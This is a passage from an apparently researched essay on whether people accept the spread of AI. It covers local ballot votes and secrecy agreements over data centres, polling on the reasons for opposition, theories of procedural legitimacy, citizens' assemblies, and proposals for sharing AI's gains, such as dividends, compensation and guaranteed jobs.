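Radical-right parties mostly campaigned against immigration and foreign competition, not robots, so a vote for them was at best an indirect protest against automation. Nicole Wu (2022) argues in *Misattributed blame?* that many workers mistake the cause of their troubles. In 2016 US survey data, workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade agreements and more supportive of immigration restrictions, even after Wu controlled for the usual explanations of those views.

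It is hard to prove that workers wrongly blamed trade for the effects of robots, because the same factory workers often faced both robots and imports, and some may have been right to blame trade. But the pattern agrees with Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, in which moving a factory abroad increased demand for protection more than new technology did. Battiston and colleagues cite similar research, in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring or immigration.

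If people blame the wrong cause, introducing machines more fairly would do little to calm them, because they aren't thinking about how the machines were introduced. A government could also face a backlash over immigration without realising that AI had helped to cause it. Data centres are different, because people can see what they are for and local officials have to approve them.

### Data centres on the ballot

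On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in 10 states, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, puts the overall vote against data centres at 77%. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on amending their charters to restrict the largest data centres, and all ten did so, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. (Ruddock counts 13 states with measures, not 10.)

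These towns are not a random sample. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, so opponents had already organised there. But opposition is nearly as high nationally. In the Gallup poll, 71% opposed a local data centre, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant.

The little effort required explains much of the contrast with the 3% who signed a petition. A few organisers collected the signatures, and everyone else only had to mark one more box on a ballot paper they were already filling in. The vote could also stop a building, which an online petition could not. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people what they would do. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), only a minority of 1,000 respondents said they would do nothing about a proposal nearby, but most of the rest would probably do nothing unless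 somebody made acting easy.

The effect on state and national elections is less clear. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had both called for a pause in construction, and Democrats won control of Georgia's utility regulator after campaigns about power bills. Groups linked to the AI industry spent millions on candidates with little success. Still, Ruddock warns that one issue rarely decides state and national campaigns, and voters were also angry about prices and corruption.

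Opponents have slowed some data center construction. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that they delayed or blocked at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. These totals include short delays as well as outright defeats, so they overstate what opponents stopped. In February, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) described ageing power grids and slow connections to them as a far greater obstacle to the industry than opposition.

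### Secret deals

Data centres are the closest thing to a test of whether an unfair process causes a backlash against AI, because developers often negotiate in secret. Local officials sign non-disclosure agreements that can forbid them even to mention that a project exists.

Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* describes one such deal in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000. In December 2023 the city's development agency signed a non-disclosure agreement with a shell company called Balloonist. The council then approved a preliminary agreement and created a special tax district to help pay for the project, without mentioning a data centre in its agendas or minutes. The agency announced a "potential data center project" 14 months after signing, and Meta did not confirm that the project was its own until December 2025. When Meta posted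 that it was honoured to join the community, a resident replied, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

That resident wanted the power to refuse as well as a hearing. Thibaut and Walker called this power decision control. Voters had the same power through the ballot measures and used it to refuse.

Secrecy evidently makes people angry. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana (a parish is equivalent to a county), every member of the board that negotiated a $3.6 billion data centre project had signed an NDA, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). The board approved the deal in April 2026 with little public discussion. At a town hall in June, officials said that an environmental study had found negligible effects, then admitted that they would not publish it, and the crowd booed. One resident, Shannon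 McManus, objected to the process rather than the outcome. McManus accepted that data centres were necessary and hoped for the jobs, but said "it's still about not being transparent with the people".

In nearby West Feliciana Parish, officials refused to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data centre. They published the agreements on water and power, the land purchases and the deal itself. Residents still worried about water, electricity, noise and the company's tax breaks. Openness seems to have removed the complaint about secrecy but not the others. This is consistent with the Swedish experiments, where better procedures raised ratings of fairness much more than they raised acceptance. But the comparison covers only two parishes, nobody surveyed the residents, and much of the account of West Feliciana comes from the parish president, who was proud of the policy.

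In Wisconsin, four of the seven big projects involved NDAs, but residents also fought projects that had none. In Port Washington, which had signed no NDA, police arrested three people at a council meeting and residents began a campaign to recall the mayor for being secretive. In DeForest, also without an NDA, officials had worked with the developer for seven months before announcing the plan. So an NDA is a poor measure of secrecy, and comparing places with and without one may miss the effect of an open process.

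There are also few places without non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for comparison. University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with a data centre or a proposal for one had signed an NDA. In Minnesota, the Minnesota Star Tribune found that four of 12 cities with data centre proposals had never signed one.

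Companies have a case for confidentiality. The chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Rapides Parish, said its plans can affect its share price, so an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Louisiana's development secretary argued that NDAs make companies willing to share more with more officials. Neither argument explains why the environmental study had to stay secret after the board approved the deal. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using NDAs with local governments, according to Bisnow. If other companies keep using them, researchers could compare how communities react to similar projects with and without NDAs, though Microsoft may also treat communities better in other ways.

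### Bills, water and noise

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words, too few mentioned secrecy or consultation for either to appear among the reported reasons. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about a fifth the local quality of life, and a similar share higher bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

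Process looks far more important in *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), which used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres, then grouped the 243 opposing posts by argument. Most of the opposing posts were about scarce resources (42.8%) or contested siting and secrecy (34.2%), followed by calls for a political halt (12.8%) and complaints about who profits and who pays (8.2%).

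The 34.2% is almost certainly too high as a measure of concern about process. The most typical words in that group were "power" and "electricity", and its sample post attacked the government of New Brunswick, Canada, for courting a data centre while warning of power shortages. That complaint is about blackouts as well as official hypocrisy. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that the groups share much of their vocabulary.

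Even so, the gap between the two results may be partly real. Gallup asked people to imagine a data centre in their area, so they had no secrecy to resent, while many Reddit users were writing about actual proposals. Complaints about process may therefore matter mostly where a project exists and residents have learned how officials handled it, which is also where people organise campaigns.

| Evidence | Bills and other costs | Resources, pollution | Process |
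|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, opponents' own reasons | about 20% | 50% resources, 16% pollution | not among the reported reasons |
| Verasight, concerns about a nearby proposal | 59% | 50% | not among the reported concerns |
| Koyama and colleagues, opposing Reddit posts | no separate group | 43% | 34%, mixed with other complaints |

A secret process can also make people doubt what they hear about the outcome. Heatmap, a climate news site, asks why residents would trust a company's figures on energy and water if it won't be open about its plans. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* (2026) reports a survey by the polling company Zencity in which only one in five people trusted local officials to give accurate information about a proposed data centre, while 57% trusted independent environmental organisations. If secrecy causes some of the worry about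 water, counting the reasons people give understates how much process matters. But some worries would remain even with perfect openness, as they did in West Feliciana.

The best attempt to rank the reasons statistically left out the decision-making process. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 YouGov survey in which the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility nearby would affect prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones, but controlling for their other expectations halved that gap. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other expectation. However, someone who dislikes a project for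 any reason will probably say that it would make life worse, so this question may partly measure support itself.

Nearly two-thirds of those respondents thought a data centre would create long-term jobs, and about as many expected economic growth. Yet average support was almost exactly neutral. Believing in the overall gain was not enough to win support, presumably because people expected others to receive it while they lived with the noise. Participants in the research for Third Way's *What's in It for Me* also complained that they had to give more than they received and that somebody else would benefit. In the survey of registered voters that Bove describes, 67% pointed to rising energy bills, and nearly as many (59%) raised a concern about distributive fairness, that companies would keep most of AI's gains.

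### Would money change opponents' minds?

Asking people how much money would change their minds can help show whether they object on principle. Researchers at the University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate would persuade them to support it. The median answer was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), while 22% would require more than $1 million. Paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million.

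The median price rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000. This suggests that many people were weighing the nuisance against the money, since the same sum matters less to a wealthier person. Someone who objected purely on principle would refuse any sum, and many in the 22% may be objectors of this kind. The amounts themselves mean little, because the offer was hypothetical and respondents had every reason to ask for a lot. In a Yale survey reported by KNPR (2026), 74% said they would be more supportive if developers took the cheaper step of helping to offset their electricity bills.

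*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* describes a conjoint experiment on data centres in Germany. The operating company's nationality had the largest effect on support, according to Heering (2025), one of the researchers, though electricity prices and water use also mattered a lot. People may prefer a company of one nationality because they distrust foreign owners, worry about security or want to keep the profits at home, and only the last of these reasons is clearly about who gains.

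### The building or the technology?

Some opponents of data centres may be voting against AI itself. Only 8% of the opponents in the survey Bove describes said they lived near a data centre. An analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks the protests, told Bove that people see stopping data centres as a way to stop AI. If that is right, neither lower bills nor an open process would satisfy them.

A poll of 2,007 Americans in August 2026 supports the view that opposition to data centres is partly opposition to AI. Supporters of building more data centres for banking, streaming and photo storage outnumbered opponents by 18 points, but for data centres that train AI models, opponents led by two points, according to *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) from ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center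 Opinion Monitor* (2026), University of Virginia researchers reached the same conclusion from an experiment comparing data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. They think people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but judge data centres by what they think of the AI industry.

Two other results, however, suggest that dislike of AI is not driving opposition to data centres. When Change Research (2026) asked about data centres, support was 35% if the question mentioned AI and 37% if it did not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points from early spring, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable.

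The Change Research result is easy to explain, because most people probably think of AI when they hear "data centre", whether or not the pollster mentions it. The Annenberg result is harder to dismiss. People may already have disliked AI, and news of local fights over data centres showed them something they could do about it. If so, the same could happen with other visible uses of AI, such as driverless lorries.

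### Attacks on property and people

Violence against AI targets was rare in 2025 and 2026, and its motives varied. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people burned several driverless Waymo taxis. The cars' cameras may have made them look like tools of the police. In April 2026, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a local data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. It is unclear from the note whether the shooter objected to the bills, the process or AI itself.

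A few days later, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors say the man they charged had written about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nobody was hurt in either of the April attacks.

Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone objects to the outcome itself, so public consultation or profit-sharing would give them no reason to accept it. The Nottinghamshire knitters, by contrast, had demands that a hosier could meet. A few more attacks would also be poor evidence that the public shared the attackers' views or was turning to violence, because one person can carry out an attack without the majority that a ballot measure needs.

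## How could the transition to advanced AI be governed so that people have reason to accept it?

A government that wanted only to avoid a backlash against AI could hide who was losing from it, or hold hearings that pleased people but changed nothing. Either might prevent protests, so a lack of protest is poor evidence that the government has treated people properly.

Normative legitimacy is whether an authority in fact has the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it does. Nearly all the research on acceptance concerns the belief, which can be wrong in either direction. If the town council holds a hearing it already plans to ignore, and the translator goes home satisfied, she is mistaken about how the council treated her. If the council consults honestly and compensates the ten people who lost out, others may still reject its decision because they have read a false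 story about the machine.

### Hearings that manage people

In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research on procedural fairness, the psychologist Robert MacCoun (2005) warns that because people value respect and a chance to speak, authorities can easily distract them from unfair results. He thought his own field had neglected this problem. In one example, a lawyer feared that a client would refuse a settlement because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair, and she then agreed to settle. In another, an insurance executive asked MacCoun how to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

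Whether the judge wronged the client is debatable, since the client wanted to be heard and was. But if she believed that her testimony could change the settlement, the judge misled her, and we can learn little from her consent about whether the terms were good.

One reply to MacCoun is that people's sense of whether they were treated fairly, though fallible, is still evidence of how an authority behaved. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students gave higher ratings to a chance to speak before the decision than to one that came too late to matter. However, according to MacCoun's account, the experimenter eased the workload after the early speakers gave their opinions, so they may have been rating a better result, not detecting that their opinions counted. Lind and colleagues also pointed out that the late speakers knew the decision was final, while a real authority might hide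 this.

High ratings are therefore weak evidence of fair treatment, and low ratings are not much better evidence of unfair treatment, since people who lose tend to call any process unfair. MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, which researchers can do without first settling what justice requires. For example, a council could publish how many of its last 20 hearings had changed a proposal, and residents could compare that number with their impression.

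The goal of governing AI should therefore be an arrangement that people would still accept if they knew how it worked and who gained from it, not acceptance alone. Surveys remain useful because they show who doesn't accept an arrangement, and those people may have noticed a real fault.

### Who has the right to decide?

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that whether power over people is justified depends on how it is exercised and who gave the powerful the right to it, as well as on its costs and benefits. Suppose that A governs B, C and D and always uses this power for good ends. The other three still have grounds for complaint. If no rules constrain A, only A's goodwill protects them from a bad decision later. And if A alone decides which ends are good, the others have no part in governing themselves, however well things turn out.

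Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board. The board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from a decision Facebook made alone. Lazar holds that authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Lazar also imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes it impossible to break the rules. Everybody there complies, but it still matters who gave the designers the right to choose the rules, so compliance can't be what makes power legitimate.

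This argument is about governing, which for Lazar means settling and enforcing the rules by which people deal with one another. It applies directly to a company that decides what a chatbot will tell millions of users, but less clearly to the translator. Clients who switch to a cheaper service are not governing her, and a defender of markets would say that they need nobody's permission. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal address the earlier question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task.

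Because people disagree about morality, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than identify the true ones. Endorsement on reflection is more demanding than acceptance, and the client in the empty courtroom might not have given it had she known more. In his later talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, the right principles are those that come out of a fair process and can be justified to the people affected. He has also argued that an AI system subject to norms of equal justice must produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. By that standard, the town should consider the ten people who lose 50 units each before it considers the 400 units the town gains.

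A company that ran a careful public consultation might largely satisfy Gabriel but fail Lazar's test, because the company would still have decided whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

### Citizens' assemblies and company consultations

A citizens' assembly brings together a group chosen to resemble the population, gives it time and expert briefings, and asks it for recommendations. It mainly serves procedural fairness, because it gives people a voice and puts the question to members with no stake in an AI company. AI companies have tried related exercises, such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to shape a language model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes both as promising first steps and proposes a set of milestones, called Democracy Levels, for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic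 control.

Critics think these exercises leave out the important decisions. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a blog post about an OpenAI call for experiments in public input, argues that participants would discuss questions the companies find a nuisance, but not who decides on new releases or who gets the money. OpenAI would also decide whether to be bound by the results.

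A similar objection applies to the constitution Anthropic has written for its Claude models, a public document about how they should behave. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, accepts that the document is serious and open, but argues that transparency is different from democratic authorisation, since the answer to who decides is still "Anthropic decides". Abiri wants the public to take part directly in drafting such documents.

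Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a more limited role for citizens. After three months of training, 100 people from across the United States would serve two-year terms on a council that selects three constitutions from a pool supplied partly by the AI companies. The council would have decision control, in Thibaut and Walker's sense, but only over the constitutions in the pool, and whoever fills the pool could leave out the one that most citizens would have wanted.

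Some evidence suggests that well-designed participation can help people accept decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 participants. It tested a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and an interactive display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. All participants then faced a decision that went against their preference. Those who had used the display thought the decision more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood other people's views better.

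This result supports the modest claim that process wins some acceptance among losers, but it is also the kind of effect that worried MacCoun, because the display made the decision seem more legitimate without making it any better for the losers. A company could show people the same display after it had already decided. Whether that would be manipulation depends on whether the experiences shown had influenced the decision and whether the company was truthful about it.

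Assemblies also reach few people, since most of the country would only hear about a national assembly of 100 in the news. In the Swedish experiments, people who only read about a decision cared much more about its content than about who had made it. An assembly is therefore more likely to help by improving a decision than by making the same decision more popular. It could improve decisions most where ordinary judgement matters as much as expertise, such as on how to divide a fund.

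### Laws, outside tests and limits on speed

Legislation passes Lazar's test more easily than a company's consultation does, because voters chose the legislators. A law could require evaluators who don't work for the developer to test a model before its release, which would remove one source of bias. A pacing rule would limit how fast companies can build more powerful models, for instance by making them wait for a set period before using a new model to develop the next. Its main purpose would be to improve the outcome by allowing time to find dangers and giving workers and governments time to adjust.

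*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the best evidence on what the public wants from regulation, a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

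People chose proposals about safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals about innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They preferred governments over firms, and international over national rules, by about 3 points each. The results differed between countries.

| Country | Purpose | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
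| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The purpose of the rules therefore mattered far more than who wrote them, which fits the general pattern that people care more about outcomes than procedure. But whether governments or firms write the rules is only a small part of procedure, and no version mentioned hearings, appeals or independent testing. No version included a drawback to the safer option either, such as slower growth, which might have changed people's choices.

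Respondents in every country agreed on average that AI needs regulation, with a mean of 5.28 on a seven-point scale. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules closer to public preferences would win more trust and compliance. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only preferences, not trust or compliance. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, although excluding them hardly changed the results.

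Some AI companies have drafted legislation to regulate their own industry. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Defenders can point out that the companies' staff know the most about the technology, and that a company asking for limits on itself may simply be worried. Both sides could be right about the same bill, so its contents are better evidence of capture than the company's motives. A bill looks more like capture if its costs fall mainly on smaller competitors, if it overrides stricter local laws, or if the regulator can act only after meeting a standard of proof it will seldom reach.

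The experiment can't show how much the public would mind a government passing a law based on a firm's draft, because it only compared rules written by governments with rules written by firms. For workplace rules, respondents had no clear preference between the two, so company authorship may do little to reduce acceptance there. It would still matter for normative legitimacy, because a legislature that adopts a text it doesn't understand has authorised it only formally.

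### Notice, reasons and appeals

Rights to notice, reasons and appeal help make particular decisions, such as a refused benefit or a layoff, procedurally fair. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that government agencies that automate decisions should treat reason-giving, participation and review as essential, alongside accuracy, because a state claims the right to govern through rules and reasons. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues more generally that no one can use AI to exercise power legitimately without certain kinds of explanation.

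There is good evidence that people want these rights, since job seekers valued an appeal even when it would correct few mistakes. People also use them when they can. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced quick, informal arbitration hearings for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to clear its courts. According to MacCoun, 92% of such cases had previously been settled privately, so few went to trial. Under the new scheme only 45% were settled privately, many more people had a hearing, and cases took longer to finish. The reason claimants and defendants gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story.

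The state had assumed that people wanted only money and speed, but it built something they wanted more. An agency or employer that offers a real human review of AI decisions should expect many people to ask for one. It will then be tempted to save money by making the review a formality, like the hearings MacCoun describes. A simple check is to publish what share of appeals succeed. If almost none do, either the system is almost perfect or nobody is really reviewing its decisions, and an outside audit could find out which.

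### Benefit agreements for data centres

Community benefits agreements address losses that fall on a particular place. *What a data center developer's community benefits agreement could mean* (Howell, 2026) describes them as legal documents that commit a developer to specific, enforceable provisions for a community. A developer might promise to pay for a new water main or to limit noise. Such agreements serve distributive fairness, and also procedural fairness if residents help negotiate them. Some of Howell's sources called them a tool of trust, while others called them empty promises.

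Developers also offer towns gifts outside any agreement. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes offers that include cash and a lazy river, a slow-moving swimming attraction. Unlike with an agreement, nobody can enforce a promised gift, and the developer decides what the town needs.

Research on whether the agreements work is thin. *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes what it describes as the first analysis of its kind, which covers only eight signed agreements. The federation also points out in *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) that the secrecy around data centres often extends to these negotiations. Residents can therefore have reason to object to how an agreement was reached, even if it shares the benefits fairly.

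Money doesn't reliably win people over either. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. People may have seen the offer as a bribe or an admission that the harm is real, or disliked it because it came from Trump. Earlier polls suggested that lower electricity bills would win support, but respondents were imagining a benefit rather than deciding whether to believe a promise.

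A good contract would satisfy only the opponents who want better terms. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) distinguishes them from residents who want to keep a project out and those who want time to examine it. Residents are still in a strong position to get a good contract. A developer's usual threat is to build elsewhere, which frightens officials who want tax revenue but matters much less to residents who expect few jobs from a data centre and would be glad to lose it.

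### Dividends, public services and guaranteed work

Most people who lose work to AI won't live near an AI facility whose terms they can negotiate, so the proposals for them, which serve distributive fairness, are national or global. A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies on behalf of citizens and could pay them a dividend. A guaranteed income would give everyone regular cash whether or not they worked, and a jobs guarantee would have the government offer work to anyone who wanted it.

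The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about such ideas. The project, which consults the public about AI, ran the survey with the Windfall Trust.

| Question | Most popular answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which society would you prefer if AI did most tasks? | Guaranteed jobs, with shorter hours (52%) | Guaranteed income (39%) |
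| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | Free public services (57%) | Cash (10%) |
| How should a global AI fund deliver its resources? | Cash straight to people (67%) | Government grants or better public services (9%) |
| Why should AI's benefits be shared? | AI is built on shared human knowledge (46%) | Compensation for lost jobs (32%), payment for personal data (13%) |

The respondents came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35, so they are not representative of the world. The country samples are too small to compare, and even the regional figures are uncertain. But a much larger American poll found similar views on jobs. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose Research survey of 12,000 people, most of whom preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. A plurality also thought every citizen should own an equal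 share of robots and AI systems, and even more supported sharing the profits. Ramamurti wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, but even Trump voters favoured broad sharing over private ownership.

People who preferred guaranteed jobs said that work gave them purpose, identity and the company of others. They weren't simply defending the jobs they had. In the global survey, 66.8% said that their job made a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6% called it a good job by their own definition. Cash would therefore replace only part of what the translator loses, and a government job that she found pointless might not replace the rest. Some respondents chose guaranteed jobs because they thought a guaranteed income would make other people lazy.

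The answers about public services and cash seem contradictory. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them. 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and nearly half named corruption as a concern about any AI fund. The questions also differed in scope, since one was about the respondent's own community and the other about a global fund. Someone could reasonably want a better hospital in their own town while doubting that a global body could build one.

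For a new fund, 52% of respondents preferred a small team of experts to govern it, but 69% wanted a large representative council once a fund reached global scale. More favored choosing the council's members for expertise (48%) than by election (34%). That would presumably worry Lazar, because an unelected council of experts may lack authority even if its decisions are good.

The reason people give for sharing affects who should get the money. Anyone can claim a share of a common inheritance, but only people who have lost something can claim compensation. In the town of 100, suppose each of the 90 winners pays 6 units into a fund, for a total of 540.

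| How the town spends the 540 units | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation, 54 units to each loser | +4 | +4 | +400 |
| Equal dividend, 5.4 units to everybody | +9.4 | −44.6 | +400 |

The dividend would probably win a vote easily, but it would leave the translator almost as badly off as before. 64% of respondents also said a fund should go first to the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. That is a sensible way to reduce poverty, but the money may not reach a translator who used to earn a decent salary. If a government used a universal dividend to settle the complaints of people who lost out, those people might be the only ones unhappy with it.

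Compensation requires showing that AI caused the loss, which will often be hard. A universal dividend avoids this problem by paying everyone. One compromise is insurance that pays anyone whose income falls sharply, whatever the cause. It would cost more than helping only those harmed by AI, but they would not have to prove that AI was responsible.

None of these polls tested whether sharing AI's wealth would make people more willing to accept AI. The nearest evidence comes from carbon taxes, which gained support when people learned how cash transfers would work. An experiment could present respondents with the same AI-driven growth, paired with a dividend, compensation, guaranteed jobs or nothing, and measure how many still wanted to slow AI down.

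### Delay, veto and imposed change

Compensation is more likely when the losers can delay the change. Organised dockers were paid to give up their work rules, while Parliament gave the stocking knitters nothing. American counties are now using this power on a large scale. Miklian counted 603 restrictions on data centres in 445 counties up to October 2026, 534 of them adopted in 2026 alone. Restrictions adopted within six months of a project's announcement were the most likely to be followed by a halt in construction. Early restrictions may only reflect a well-organised county or a weak project, but timing plausibly matters, because developers gain legal rights and sunk costs as a project proceeds.

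Suppose that the machine's gains and losses recur every year. With a half-year pause, the 90 winners would lose about 450 units and the ten losers would be spared about 250, leaving the town 200 units worse off. If the ten used the pause to win the compensation in the table, each of them would be 54 units a year better off than without a deal, and each of the 90 would be 6 worse off. These payments don't change the total, so someone who cares only about aggregate gains should see the pause as a waste. Someone who thinks the losers have a claim to be repaid could see the 200-unit loss as reasonable, provided that the pause really leads to a deal.

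A permanent veto is harder to defend because ten people could use it to deprive 90 others of their gains for good, or demand nearly all of those gains in exchange for consent. Vetoes also do not reliably go to the people who need them. Miklian cites research on land-use disputes in which homeowners with time to attend hearings had disproportionate influence. On the West Coast docks, the senior men could vote on the deal but the B men could not. Giving a veto to whoever is organised therefore fits poorly with Gabriel's standard, which puts the worst-off first.

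A refusal can also move the harm elsewhere, because the developer may go to a poorer county or one without a local newspaper. Miklian found that residents of these "news deserts" often didn't hear about a project within the first six months, when resistance was most effective. The study did not follow rejected developers to their next site, so how often this happens is unknown.

Imposing change also causes problems, some of them delayed. Britain had to suppress the Luddites by force, and threshing machines were slow to return to southern England after the Swing riots. In the Irish experiment with repeated mock referendums, people who kept losing thought less of the political system. An authority that can ignore objections also loses information, because the people most exposed to a new technology are often the first to see its flaws. Once it has imposed a change, it has little reason to compensate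 the people who lose from it.

How quickly society should adopt advanced AI depends partly on which mistakes are harder to undo. Adopting a dangerous system too quickly may leave no chance to correct the error, while adopting a useful one too slowly means some patients will die of diseases it would have helped to cure. People who fear the first mistake will accept much longer delays than people who fear the second, and both groups can say they are protecting those with no voice.

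A delay with a fixed end can give the people affected by a change time to bargain over it, but the delay alone can't stop the change. After a public hearing in March 2026, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved a 180-day pause on applications for very large data centres so that it could set conditions with the public's help. The East Coast dockers' contract gives the union and employers about five months to agree on new technology before an arbitrator decides. Such a delay would fail if the authority treated it as a formality, or if the people affected had nobody to bargain for them.

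A fixed pause is harder to arrange between countries, because a country that pauses may expect a rival to carry on. A pacing agreement would depend on both China and the United States, but in the seven-country experiment Chinese respondents preferred national rules on AI, and Americans had no clear preference for international ones. A government that thinks it is in a race may also claim that it has no time to consult anyone. Lazar accepts that a grave and urgent threat can justify unaccountable power, but only in rare emergencies. A race could last for years, though, and a government could use it to excuse every decision it made in that time.

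People outside the leading countries have even less say. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, argue that discussion of global AI rules has mostly been about ethical principles and largely neglected who should have a say. A translator in Brazil may lose her work because of decisions made in California, where she can't vote, speak at a hearing or go on strike.
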